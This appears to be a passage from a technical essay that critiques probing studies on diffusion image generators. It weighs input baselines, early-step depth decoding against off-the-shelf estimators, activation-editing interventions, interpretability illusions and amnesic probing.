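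A predictor that ignores the image would probably score well above zero on layout too. Chen and colleagues shifted the object masks by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, as they did the depth maps, and the shifted masks still overlapped the originals with a median Dice of 0.46. A square mask would need sides of roughly 320 pixels, covering about two fifths of the frame, to overlap that much with its shifted copy. If that size is typical, a predictor that marks every pixel as object would score about 0.57. Islam and colleagues point out that objects that stand out also tend to be near the centre, so a fixed blob in the middle of the frame might score higher still. Compared with these baselines, the autoencoder's 0.71 and the generator's 0.85 are both less impressive, although the generator's masks are still clearly better.

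The difference between the two tasks makes sense. A salient object often differs from its background in colour and texture, which an autoencoder has to preserve to reconstruct the picture. To estimate depth, a network has to relate a patch to the horizon, the ground beneath it and objects of known size, which reconstruction doesn't require. The presence version of the objection is therefore much stronger for layout than for depth.

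The autoencoder is still not a pure input baseline. Its self-attention layer is trained, so it may do better than the latent itself, but its training does not reward making position easy to read. The autoencoder's depth error of 0.84 therefore does not reliably indicate how well a probe on position would do.

### The missing baselines

Zhan et al. and El Banani et al. mostly compared trained networks with one another. Such rankings are informative, but they hide any contribution that all the networks share, probably including information about position.

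Chen and colleagues report no baseline that uses position, an average map or patches of pixels. For a probe on a 16 × 16 layer, where each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the picture, the missing baselines would look like this:

| Baseline | What the probe receives for each cell | What a good score would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Position | its row and column | depth follows a sloping plane, as over flat ground |
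| Average map | its place in the grid, with one average per place | the pictures share a typical composition |
| Pixel patch | 3,072 colour values | local colour and brightness suggest depth, as with pale sky |
| Latent patch | 64 numbers | the same, after compression |

For layout, the average map would be a blob near the centre, and measuring its Dice score would replace the guess of 0.57.

A linear probe on pixels can miss cues that are plainly in the picture, such as blur. Neighbouring pixels differ strongly in a sharp patch of stripes but not in a blurred one. Swapping the light and dark stripes reverses every difference, so a weighted sum of pixels that is high for one sharp patch is low for the other, and the sum can't identify sharpness in general. Adding up the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs, gives a high total for both patches. A fair baseline should include a few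 simple measurements like this.

The same problem has come up in research on video generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a generator's internal states can tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones, and that this information is "absent from the VAE latent input", the compressed video that the generator receives. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* tested the claim of absence on the latents of the video generator Wan 2.1. A probe given the size of each local change between consecutive frames picked the plausible video from a pair 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The information was therefore already in the latents, and a fixed calculation made it readable by the probe.

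### Computing the gain

The simplest way to credit the network is to subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. This can go wrong if the two contain different information. Suppose position explains 40 per cent of the variation in depth, and a layer explains 45 per cent. The difference is only 5 points. But if a probe that receives both explains 70 per cent, the layer adds 30 points to what position supplies. The better measure, known as conditional probing, is therefore

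$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{baseline} + \text{layer}) - \text{score}(\text{baseline})$$

The baseline should be the strongest available, which in practice is one probe given the position, the pixel patch, the latent and any simple measurements together.

Gains also need reading in context, because a gain of 10 points means more when little variation is left to explain. For probes that predict a value together with a margin of uncertainty, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* derives the usable information that a layer adds from the shares of variation explained by the baseline ($R^2_b$) and by both together ($R^2_{b+a}$):

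$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1 - R^2_b}{1 - R^2_{b+a}}$$

An improvement from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.11 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An improvement from 85 to 95 per cent adds 0.55 nats, because it removes two thirds of the remaining error.

Each probe also needs its own tuning. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a probe on an untrained copy of the image encoder DINOv3 had an $R^2$ of 0.33 with a fixed penalty on large weights. Tuning the penalty separately for each network raised this to 0.66, but raised the trained network's score only from 0.88 to 0.91. The fixed penalty had caused more than half of the apparent gap, because the untrained features varied much less and the penalty therefore lowered their probe's score much more. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training passes for every probe "for a fair comparison".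 This may have similarly lowered the scores for their untrained copy and their autoencoder probe, if those activations had a smaller spread.

With few training pictures, a position probe has an advantage unrelated to what the network represents, because it has three weights and a probe on a 16 × 16 layer has 1,280. Researchers should check that a gain persists as the number of pictures grows.

How to interpret Chen and colleagues' experiment depends on the RMSE of the strongest baseline, which is unknown. Suppose again that a constant guess has an error of about 1. If the baseline had an RMSE of 0.85, about the same as the autoencoder, most of the improvement from 1 to the generator's 0.47 would be attributable to the generator. At 0.55, most of it would be attributable to the picture.

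### Input baselines on generators

Input baselines on image generators are rare. Ding's experiment is the clearest, though it concerns viewing direction instead of depth. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor and moved the camera around them. The renderer kept the centres of both spheres on the same two pixels, so their position in the frame could not reveal the camera's direction. Ding then fitted a linear readout to predict that direction from the features at the two spheres, using either each network's best layer or its input embedding, the numbers that enter the first layer. The table gives the average error in degrees for new scenes and camera paths close to those in the training set. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

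| Generator | Input embedding | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 28.6 | 2.1 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| PixArt-α | 30.6 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 40.1 | 6.5 |

The direction was far easier to read from every generator's activations than from the input embedding. Part of the gain may come from combining information from across the picture, since the input embedding at a sphere covers only that small area, while later layers can bring in its shadow and the floor. The encoder DINOv2 showed a similar improvement, from 20.0 to 2.6 degrees, so the gain is not specific to generators. A small network given measurements of the objects' outlines and shadows did about as well as the generators on these views, which makes it a stronger baseline than the input embedding.

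Video researchers have started to build the baseline into their experiments. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) probes video generators' activations for physical quantities. It also fits the same kind of probe to the noisy latent together with the latent of the video's starting image. It averages these latents over the same region as the activations, so the two probes differ only in their inputs.

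*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* gives the most thorough calculation of the gain from probing activations, using generators of human movement. Its probes predict, a fifth of the way through denoising, how well balanced the body will be in the finished motion. On one model, a linear probe on the best layer reached an $R^2$ of 0.84, against 0.38 for a probe on the noisy input. The network had clearly made balance easier to read. But the model also produces an estimate of the finished motion at each step. A carefully tuned nonlinear probe on that estimate reached 0.89, and adding the layer's activations did not improve the result.

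The gain over the noisy input shows that the network makes balance easier to read. Adding the layer to the estimate gives no gain, so the layer holds no readable information about balance that the model's output lacks. Adding the layer did help for one other property, the rate at which a jumping body falls. It raised $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.43, and the advantage faded as denoising went on.

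## Off-the-shelf depth estimators and the early denoising steps

Chen and colleagues ran MiDaS, an ordinary depth estimator, on the finished pictures to get labels for their probes. They also ran it on the unfinished pictures as a baseline, to see what it could recover at the same stage as the probes. This comparison is their best evidence against the objection, because the probes could read depth much earlier in denoising than MiDaS could.

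### MiDaS as the source of the labels

A probe trained on MiDaS's maps learns to imitate MiDaS, including its mistakes. Suppose a generated picture shows a wall with a mural of a long corridor. If MiDaS estimates depth as if the corridor were real, a probe that correctly predicted a flat wall would get a worse score. Generated pictures have no true depth to compare against, so nobody can count such errors.

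The choice of estimator can change which method looks best. In *Heeding the Inner Voice*, Konovalova, Idrisov and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes the image generator FLUX.1 follow a given depth map. They used two estimators to measure how closely the finished pictures matched the map: DPT-Large, from the group that built MiDaS, and the unrelated Depth Anything V2.

| Extra training signal | Depth error according to DPT-Large | Depth error according to Depth Anything V2 |
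|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| Depth read from the picture by DPT-Hybrid | 29.2 | 32.4 |
| Depth read from the activations by a probe | 32.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 27.9 | 31.5 |

Training against DPT-Hybrid lowered the error by 3.9 points when measured with a closely related DPT model, but by only 1.5 points when measured with Depth Anything V2. The two DPT models probably share some mistakes, which would make this kind of training look more effective than it is. Chen and colleagues' RMSE likewise measures agreement with MiDaS. Scoring their probes against a second estimator would show how much of that agreement is specific to MiDaS.

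### Depth before the picture

The depth labels come from running MiDaS on the finished picture, so MiDaS matches them exactly there and is a useful baseline only at earlier steps. The labels are the same at every step, so a probe at step 5 has to predict the depth map of a picture that the generator has not finished making.

The probes outlined the main object at step 2 and, in one example, the layout of a hotel room by step 5. For comparison, Chen and colleagues decoded the partly denoised latent after each step and ran TRACER and MiDaS on the resulting image. TRACER could not find the object in the noisy images, and MiDaS failed until step 11. The comparison slightly favored TRACER and MiDaS, because their images came from the latent after each step, whereas the activations came from the noisier latent before it.

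Chen and colleagues also fitted probes to the autoencoder's self-attention layer at step 5:

| Probe on | Layout: Dice (higher is better) | Depth: RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.96 |

If the depth maps have a standard deviation of one, the probe on the generator explained about 72 per cent of the variation in depth, and the probe on the autoencoder explained about 8 per cent.

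Kulkarni and colleagues found the same pattern. Their probes recovered the object, depth and shading from about step 3, while the off-the-shelf networks needed until about step 10. They also ran the image classifier VGG-16 on the intermediate images. For a picture of an orange, its top label was "dishrag" for the first five steps and became "orange" only at step 11. They concluded that the generator "is not encoding information in the actual image" in the early steps.

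Depth can be decoded before there is a recognisable picture, which is the strongest reply to the objection that it is decodable only because the picture displays it. Position in the frame cannot explain the whole result either. A patch's row is the same at every step, so a probe that relied on position alone should do about as well at step 1 as at step 5, but the scores climbed steeply over those steps. Position may still account for part of the score at step 1.

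### What noise does to an estimator and to an image

MiDaS learned from clean images, so its failure on noisy ones is weak evidence about what they contain. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that ready-made networks used to steer generators fail to give meaningful guidance on noisy input because they probably learned from clean images only. In *RoboDepth* (2023), a benchmark of depth estimation on corrupted photographs, Gaussian noise raised the errors of the estimators AdaBins and BTS far more than those of DPT. The step at which MiDaS starts to work therefore depends partly on how well MiDaS tolerates noise.

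The autoencoder was also trained on clean images, so it has the same disadvantage. Its Dice of 0.15 at step 5 is probably lower than a probe would get by marking every pixel as object. This shows that one layer of a network built for clean latents is a poor place to look for layout. The layout information cannot be missing, because the starting noise and the prompt determine the finished image.

Noise also does not destroy all parts of an image equally. A noisy latent is a weighted sum of the clean latent $z_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

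$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the timestep $t$ rises. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, split images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. If $C_i$ is the variance of frequency $i$ across images, its signal-to-noise ratio is

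$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(i) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\, C_i}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The noise is equally strong at every frequency, but in natural images $C_i$ is orders of magnitude larger for low frequencies than for high ones. In a very noisy image with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.1$, a broad shape with variance 100 has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11, while a fine texture with variance 0.1 has a ratio of about 0.01. Broad shapes remain visible because they can be averaged over many cells. Averaging 64 neighbouring cells reduces the standard deviation of the noise to an eighth of its value in a single cell, but a stretch of sky that covers all 64 keeps its value.

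Coarse layout is mostly in an image's low frequencies, so a network that can average over large areas can find it even when the image looks like static to a person. Generation reverses the noising, so broad shapes appear first and details later. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) describes the same order for latent diffusion.

Falck and colleagues tested whether the coarse-to-fine order matters by changing the noise so that it corrupted all frequencies at the same rate. The resulting models no longer produced coarse structure first, yet they did about as well on standard image benchmarks. The early appearance of layout therefore depends largely on the kind of noise developers chose, so it is weak evidence that the generator plans a scene and then fills it in.

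### Layout in the starting noise

Some of the layout is predictable before the first denoising step. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, drew 20,000 grids of starting noise and generated images from each one with 25 prompts, five for each of five objects (a stop sign, a bear, a sports ball, a handbag and an apple). An object detector located the object in each image. For nearly a tenth of the grids, the sports ball appeared in almost the same place in all five images generated from the sports ball prompts.

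Ban and colleagues then trained a detector to predict the object's position from the noise, without running the generator. It scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how reliably predicted boxes overlap the true ones. A control detector, trained on boxes from other noise grids, scored 0.201. Much of the score therefore comes from where objects usually appear, but the noise adds some information about position. A detector that also had to name the object scored only 0.091, so the noise influences where an object goes but not what it is.

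The noise causally influences where objects appear. When Ban and colleagues copied a patch that attracted objects into another noise grid, an object often appeared at the new place. They also prompted for an object on the right while using noise with a strong patch on the left. The object appeared on the right in 35.0 per cent of the images and on the left in 32.5 per cent. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that, with fixed noise, objects appear in similar positions across different prompts.

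This makes the outline at step 2 less surprising. An object's position can partly be read from the network's first input, though only by a detector that has learned how a particular generator treats its noise. Neither study measured depth, so the result does not extend to it. The detector's score of 0.325 is also modest, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary detectors on photographs.

### The predicted clean image

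Chen and colleagues gave MiDaS the partly denoised latent, decoded into an image. But at every step the network also computes, in effect, a guess at the finished picture. Solving the noising equation for $z_0$, with the network's noise estimate in place of the true noise, gives the predicted clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

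For example, one number in the latent might have a clean value of 1.0 and added noise of −0.5. If $\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.36, the two weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the noisy value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.35, the predicted clean value is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35) / 0.6 = 0.8. An error of 0.15 in the noise estimate therefore produces an error of 0.2 in the predicted clean value. With $\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.01, near the start of generation, the same noise error would produce an error of about 1.5.

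Early predictions are therefore rough, and they are also blurry because the training loss penalises squared errors. If a dark patch could become either a car or a bush, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is an average of the two. Still, *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that the predicted clean image often shows recognisable content before denoising ends.

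Running MiDaS on the generator's draft of the picture at a given step is a fairer baseline, because the draft is closer to the images MiDaS was trained on and includes what the network computed at that step. If MiDaS could read depth from the draft as well as the probe does from the activations, there would be no reason to think that the activations contain a scene beyond the draft.

Researchers could also add noise to photographs with known depth and train a depth estimator on them. This would test whether depth can be computed from the noisy input without a generator. If the estimator matched the probe at step 5, the probe's early success would show only that noisy images still contain depth cues.

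### Who has run the fairer baselines

Konovalova and colleagues ran the predicted-clean-image baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At many noise levels, they applied DPT to the predicted clean image and a probe to the U-Net's activations, then compared both results with the depth map of the finished picture. The probe was closer to the final depth map, especially early in generation. DPT's error rose substantially at the noisy timesteps, and from about timestep 400 upward, out of 1,000, the predicted images were increasingly blurry and DPT became unreliable.

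If Chen and colleagues spaced their 15 steps evenly, timestep 400 falls at about step 9 or 10. The fairer baseline would then have let a ready-made estimator work only a step or two earlier than MiDaS's step 11. *ControlNet++* (2024) sets a stricter limit. It uses DPT's reading of the predicted image as a training signal only up to timestep 200, because the prediction is accurate only when there is little noise.

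This supports the reply, but the comparison still gives the probe an advantage, because Konovalova and colleagues trained it on activations from noisy latents and did not retrain DPT on blurry images. Their probe is also a convolutional network with 8.5 million weights, thousands of times as many as Chen and colleagues' linear probe, so it can do much of the depth estimation itself.

The motion generators show how much such an imbalance can matter. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* also covers MotionDiffuse, which predicts noise, as Stable Diffusion does. For the balance of the finished motion, predicted a fifth of the way through denoising, the scores were:

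| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Standard formula applied to the predicted clean motion | 0.12 |
| Linear probe on a layer's activations | 0.62 |
| Tuned probe on the same layer | 0.70 |
| Tuned probe on the predicted clean motion | 0.82 |

The standard formula had the same role as DPT, since it was designed for finished motions and was not trained on rough ones. When the readout of the model's draft was also trained, it did better than any readout of the layer, although the first two rows alone suggest that the activations hold knowledge the draft lacks. It is unknown whether the same would happen with depth in images, because Konovalova and colleagues did not train a readout of the predicted image.

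*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf evaluator on FLUX.1's predicted clean image at an early checkpoint and concluded that judging quality early requires a dedicated probe on the activations. This argument has a similar gap, because the evaluator had not been trained on such images either.

In *DAG*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) considered the other baseline, an estimator trained on noisy images. They wanted to steer generators of bedrooms and churches towards plausible depth, but judged that a large estimator of this kind would be hard to obtain. Instead, they trained a small nonlinear network on the generator's activations, with labels from DPT. Training on 100 labelled images worked nearly as well as training on 1,000. At timesteps of 800 and above, the network's predictions contained no useful information about depth. With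 evenly spaced steps, timestep 800 falls just before step 4 of the 15 that Chen and colleagues used, which fits the early rise in their depth scores.

The student replication does not fill the gap, because Kulkarni and colleagues ran MiDaS and the other networks on the same kind of intermediate image as Chen and colleagues did.

### What a denoiser has to compute

Given the noisy latent, the noise determines the clean latent and vice versa, so training a network to predict the noise also trains it to guess the clean image. When the input is very noisy, mostly broad shapes are recoverable, so a good denoiser has to work out roughly where the sky, the ground and the main object are.

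At step 5, Stable Diffusion turns an input in which depth is hard to read into activations from which a weighted sum recovers most of MiDaS's final map. Being able to decode depth this early is thus evidence of real computation, and it weakens the claim that the probe only reads what is plain in the input. But we should also expect this from a network that predicts clean pictures, whether or not it represents distance as such. A draft with a pale band at the top, a darker floor and a large shape in the middle already implies much of the depth map.

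The advantage at early denoising steps also does not set generators apart from other image networks. DINOv2 and the classifiers that rivalled Stable Diffusion on clean photographs were not trained on heavily noised images, so if they failed on such images, their training data would explain the failure as much as any weakness in representing depth.

To show that the activations contain more than a draft of the image, a probe would have to outperform an equally well-trained readout of the predicted clean image. Any such advantage would be temporary, because the finished picture comes from the last prediction. In the motion generators, probes had one clear advantage, in reading the fall rate of jumps, and it had nearly disappeared three fifths of the way through denoising.

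## Do interventions answer the objection?

A probe may read depth accurately from Stable Diffusion's activations early in denoising even if the generator doesn't use that information. Similarly, a speedometer needle closely follows a car's speed, but pushing the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. To learn whether the decoded depth is like the needle, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the picture, as Chen and colleagues did.

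### Moving an object from inside the network

For each of their 371 test pictures, Chen and colleagues made five targets by shifting TRACER's mask of the main object 90 to 120 pixels sideways and 90 to 120 pixels up or down, for a total of 1,855. They then generated each picture again with the same prompt, starting noise and weights, and tried to make the object appear in the new place by changing only the activations.

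The procedure interrupts the network at a chosen layer, before that layer passes its activations on. The probe $p$, with its weights frozen, reads the activations $a_{l,t}$, and a loss function measures how far the reading is from the shifted mask $d'$. The gradient of this loss,

$$g = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p(a_{l,t}),\, d'\big)}{\partial a_{l,t}}$$

gives, for every number in the layer, how the mismatch would change if that number rose slightly. Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, uses the gradient to adjust the numbers repeatedly until the probe's reading matches the shifted mask. The network then continues from the edited activations, so the edit also affects later layers and steps.

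For layout, Chen and colleagues edited the decoder's nine self-attention layers during the first five steps. Editing more steps had made almost no difference in preliminary trials. For depth, they shifted the MiDaS map in the same way, filled the empty strips with the values at the map's edge, and edited all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps. They then ran TRACER and MiDaS on the new pictures and compared the results with the targets. As a baseline, they compared the unedited pictures with the same targets.

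| Median over about 1,855 edits | Unedited pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: Dice with the shifted mask (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth: RMSE against the shifted map (lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

Both medians moved well towards the target without reaching it. If the depth maps have a standard deviation of one, the correlation between the picture's depth map and the target rose from about 0.48 to about 0.80. For layout, the probe's reading at step 5 of an unedited run matches the finished object with a Dice of 0.84. After an edit, the reading matches the target, but the finished object overlaps the target with a Dice of only 0.69. The finished object therefore matches an edited reading less closely than it matches an unedited one.

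Chen and colleagues also shifted the mask a little further each time to produce a series of pictures in which a motorbike moves across the frame.

### Did the edits change depth or only position?

The 1,855 depth edits mostly repeat the layout test with a different probe, because each target was the original depth map shifted across the frame. If the generator redraws the same scene 100 pixels further right and 100 pixels lower, the MiDaS map shifts with it and the RMSE falls, though no object has moved nearer or farther away. A network that tracked where shapes lie in the image but not how far away they are could pass this test.

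Only a small additional experiment changed distance itself. Chen and colleagues copied the main object's part of the depth map to another place in the map, so that the target contained two objects at the same depth. They then increased the copy's depth in stages. A second object appeared in the right place in the pictures, and as its target depth increased, it became blurred in some pictures and smaller in one.

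Chen and colleagues had already made the distant object smaller in the target to keep the map consistent with perspective, so the shrinking is not strong evidence. The blur is more interesting because a depth map contains no blur, so the generator must have supplied it. But backgrounds in photographs are often blurred, and an edit that encoded "background" or "out of focus" rather than depth would have had the same effect. The experiment also has no scores because they had to alter each map by hand.

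### Some edit has to work

The objection can also be raised against the layout result. Activations cause the picture, so some change to them must change its layout and depth, and a single 16 × 16 layer has 327,680 numbers to adjust. We should therefore expect some edit to work, and the question is whether the probe's edit worked because of what the probe had found.

For a linear probe, the gradient in each cell is the probe's weight vector $W$ multiplied by a single number, so ordinary gradient descent would move every cell along $W$. But Adam divides each activation's step by the typical size of its gradient. Suppose a cell has two activations, with probe weights of 0.4 and 0.1. Gradient descent changes the first four times as much as the second, while Adam changes both by the same amount. The edit therefore depends on the signs of the weights but not their sizes. If the weights are spread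 like a bell curve, it points about 37 degrees away from $W$. The project page describes the edit as a shift along the axis that the probe identified, which is only roughly true.

The edit also contains the target's outline, because it pushes the cells inside the shifted mask one way and the cells outside it the other way. Perhaps any strong disturbance with the outline of an object leads the network to draw an object there, whatever its direction within each cell. This is plausible, because Ban and colleagues could often make an object appear in a new place by copying a patch of starting noise there.

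Comparing edited with unedited pictures cannot rule this out. The right control is an edit of the same size and outline that uses a random direction in each cell. Random noise without the outline would be too weak a control, because it contains no information about where the object should go. Another useful control is a mismatched probe, such as one fitted to shading or to the depth maps of other pictures. If either control moved the object as reliably as the real probe, the probe's direction would be irrelevant. Chen and colleagues report neither control.

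### Steering with a predictor outside the generator

Editing activations with a probe's gradient resembles guidance, in which the gradient of a separate predictor steers generation. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* describes a version that changes the noise estimate at each step:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{z_t}\,\ell\big(c,\, f(\hat z_0)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, applied to the predicted clean image $\hat z_0$. The function $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the prediction and the target $c$, and $s(t)$ sets the strength. The predictor can be a ready-made network that has no access to the generator's activations. With a segmentation network as $f$, Stable Diffusion drew dogs whose outlines matched a given map "nearly perfectly", though this judgement is based on example pictures, not a score. With an object detector, the objects named in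 the prompt appeared inside the chosen boxes. An outside predictor can therefore change the layout roughly as Chen and colleagues did.

Go, Lee and colleagues (2022) did the same for depth in *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models*. They guided GLIDE, an early text-to-image generator, with the depth estimator MiDaS, using an empty prompt and target depth maps taken from photographs. With unmodified MiDaS, the pictures had nothing to do with the targets. They then adapted MiDaS to noisy images by training five sets of small adjustments, one for each fifth of the noise range, to reproduce on a noisy image the original MiDaS's output on the clean version. With these adapted estimators, the generated pictures lined up with the edges in the target depth maps.

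Go and colleagues show the depth results only as examples, but they measured the same method with an image classifier in place of MiDaS. In one setting, the FID of the generated images (lower is better) was 40.2 without guidance, 38.7 with the unmodified classifier and 29.7 with the adapted one.

MiDaS had no access to GLIDE's activations, yet its gradient still produced pictures that matched the target depth map. Successfully imposing a depth map therefore does not show that the predictor has found something the generator uses.

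Some methods fall between external guidance and Chen and colleagues' edits. *Readout Guidance* (2023) trains small networks on Stable Diffusion's own activations, with MiDaS labels for depth, and sends their gradient back through the generator to the latent. It, too, shows depth control only in example pictures, but it measures control of human poses. For poses, training on 8,500 images gave about the same accuracy as an add-on trained on three million. Kim and colleagues also sent a depth predictor's gradient through the generator, but they computed it by comparing two of the predictor's own readings. This can make a picture's depth more consistent, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, it cannot impose a chosen depth map.

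Chen and colleagues' intervention only partly resembles guidance, and the difference supports their case. In Go and colleagues' method, the gradient comes from a deep network trained to recognise depth in images, and it acts directly on the forming picture. A linear probe has one weight per activation and is never trained on pixels, and its gradient reaches back only to the layer it reads. The generator's later layers have to turn the change into a redrawn scene. If those layers did not respond systematically to the probe's direction, the object would not have moved towards the target.

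Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same generator and targets, so it is unclear how much stronger this makes the evidence. Such a comparison should also check image quality, because *Readout Guidance* warns that its method sometimes produces cartoonish or unrealistic images that still satisfy the predictor.

### What the probe's direction adds

The best argument for the intervention is that Chen and colleagues obtained the direction from a linear probe, which is fitted only to activations and labels, without any edits. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, sort methods for finding directions in a network's activations by what their training rewards. Some search for a direction that changes the output when edited, so their training selects for an effect on the output.

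Many quantities in the activations correlate with depth, so the probe could have found one that is like the speedometer needle, where changing it would not affect the picture. Steering along a readable direction has failed in other networks. An attempt to rotate the viewpoint in the image generator PixArt-α was unsuccessful, and with a probe on a robot-control network, researchers could read a property but not steer it. Chen and colleagues' edits changed the picture in the intended direction, which is evidence that the probe had found something with an effect, though that could be a depth cue such as blur rather than distance itself.

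Chen and colleagues looked at the pictures when they chose how many steps to edit, but choosing a few settings this way is a far weaker form of optimization than training a direction for its effect on the pictures.

### How an edit along one direction can mislead

Research on language models gives a more basic reason for caution, which is that an edit can change the output as intended by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a common kind of edit in which researchers run a network on two inputs and copy the component of the activations along one direction from one run to the other.

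Their simplest example is a network whose three hidden numbers are $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. The output is the third number plus twice the second, so it equals $x$. The first number is disconnected, since it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Copying the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the network's run on 5 into its run on 1 changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The network never uses this direction to carry the input to the output, though the copying makes it seem to. The output changes because the disconnected number varies with the input and the dormant number affects the output.

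Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in the language model GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, editing the model's activations along a direction trained for its effect on the output lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, while copying the entire layer did not lower it at all. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same task in another part of GPT-2 that further tests supported, and they do not reject such edits altogether.

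Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part of it that cannot affect the next computation, then checking whether the edit still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third hidden number in the small network, which does carry the signal. Only 20 per cent of the effect survived, so a correct explanation failed the test. But this result depends on the remaining part of the direction keeping its reduced length. If it is rescaled to unit length, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the full effect returns.

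Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. In the layers in question, the edits produced the intended answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while GPT-2 normally solves 91.6 per cent. They see this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that avoids the argument over labels. It copies the whole state at the same place and uses the effect as a reference. To a first approximation, the effects of separate, perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained for their effect often exceed the reference, and that changing only the training goal removes most of the excess.

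This risk is smaller for Chen and colleagues' probes, because a dormant direction does not vary with depth, so a probe is unlikely to give it much weight. But their edits do not follow the probe's weights exactly. The Adam optimizer moves every activation by a similar amount, so an edit can move activations along directions to which the probe gives little weight, including dormant ones.

The whole-state check would work in an image generator. Researchers could generate a second picture with the object at the target position, perhaps from a shifted copy of the starting noise. They could then copy all the activations of the edited layers from that run into the original run and measure how far the object moves. If the probe's edit moved the object further than the full copy did, the excess would come from the edit, not the generator's normal processing.

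### Erasing depth

Another way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what was left until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

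Before any removal, the model was correct about 94 per cent of the time. This figure is so high because the test words were visible to the model.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
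| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Erasing grammatical relations nearly destroyed the model's accuracy, but so did removing 738 random directions out of BERT's 768. The damage alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses these relations. The gap between erasure and random removal was much larger for broad parts of speech, which is good evidence that the model uses them. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent from guessing, yet erasing this property did no harm. Across the properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage erasure caused.

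On BERT's usual training task, predicting hidden words, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent. Random removal lowered it to 57.5. Whether BERT appears to use the information therefore depends somewhat on the task.

Elazar and colleagues added a control to check whether erasing a property had removed other information too. They gave the property back to the model as a separate input and retrained the last stage. If accuracy recovered, losing the property had caused the drop. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only partly for grammatical relations, so erasing those had also removed something else.

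Nobody seems to have run this test on depth in an image generator. The closest experiment is Sanghavi's, on a transformer trained to classify photographs. Sanghavi removed the direction that a linear depth probe reads, which raised the depth error by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction changed it by less than 1 per cent at most layers.

The error measured here is the depth probe's, not the classifier's. Removing the probe's own direction makes its weighted sum zero for every patch, so it gives the same answer everywhere. Its error therefore had to rise whether or not the classifier uses depth, and the random control doesn't change that. Sanghavi also found that the error grew smoothly as he removed more of the direction, which follows from the same arithmetic.

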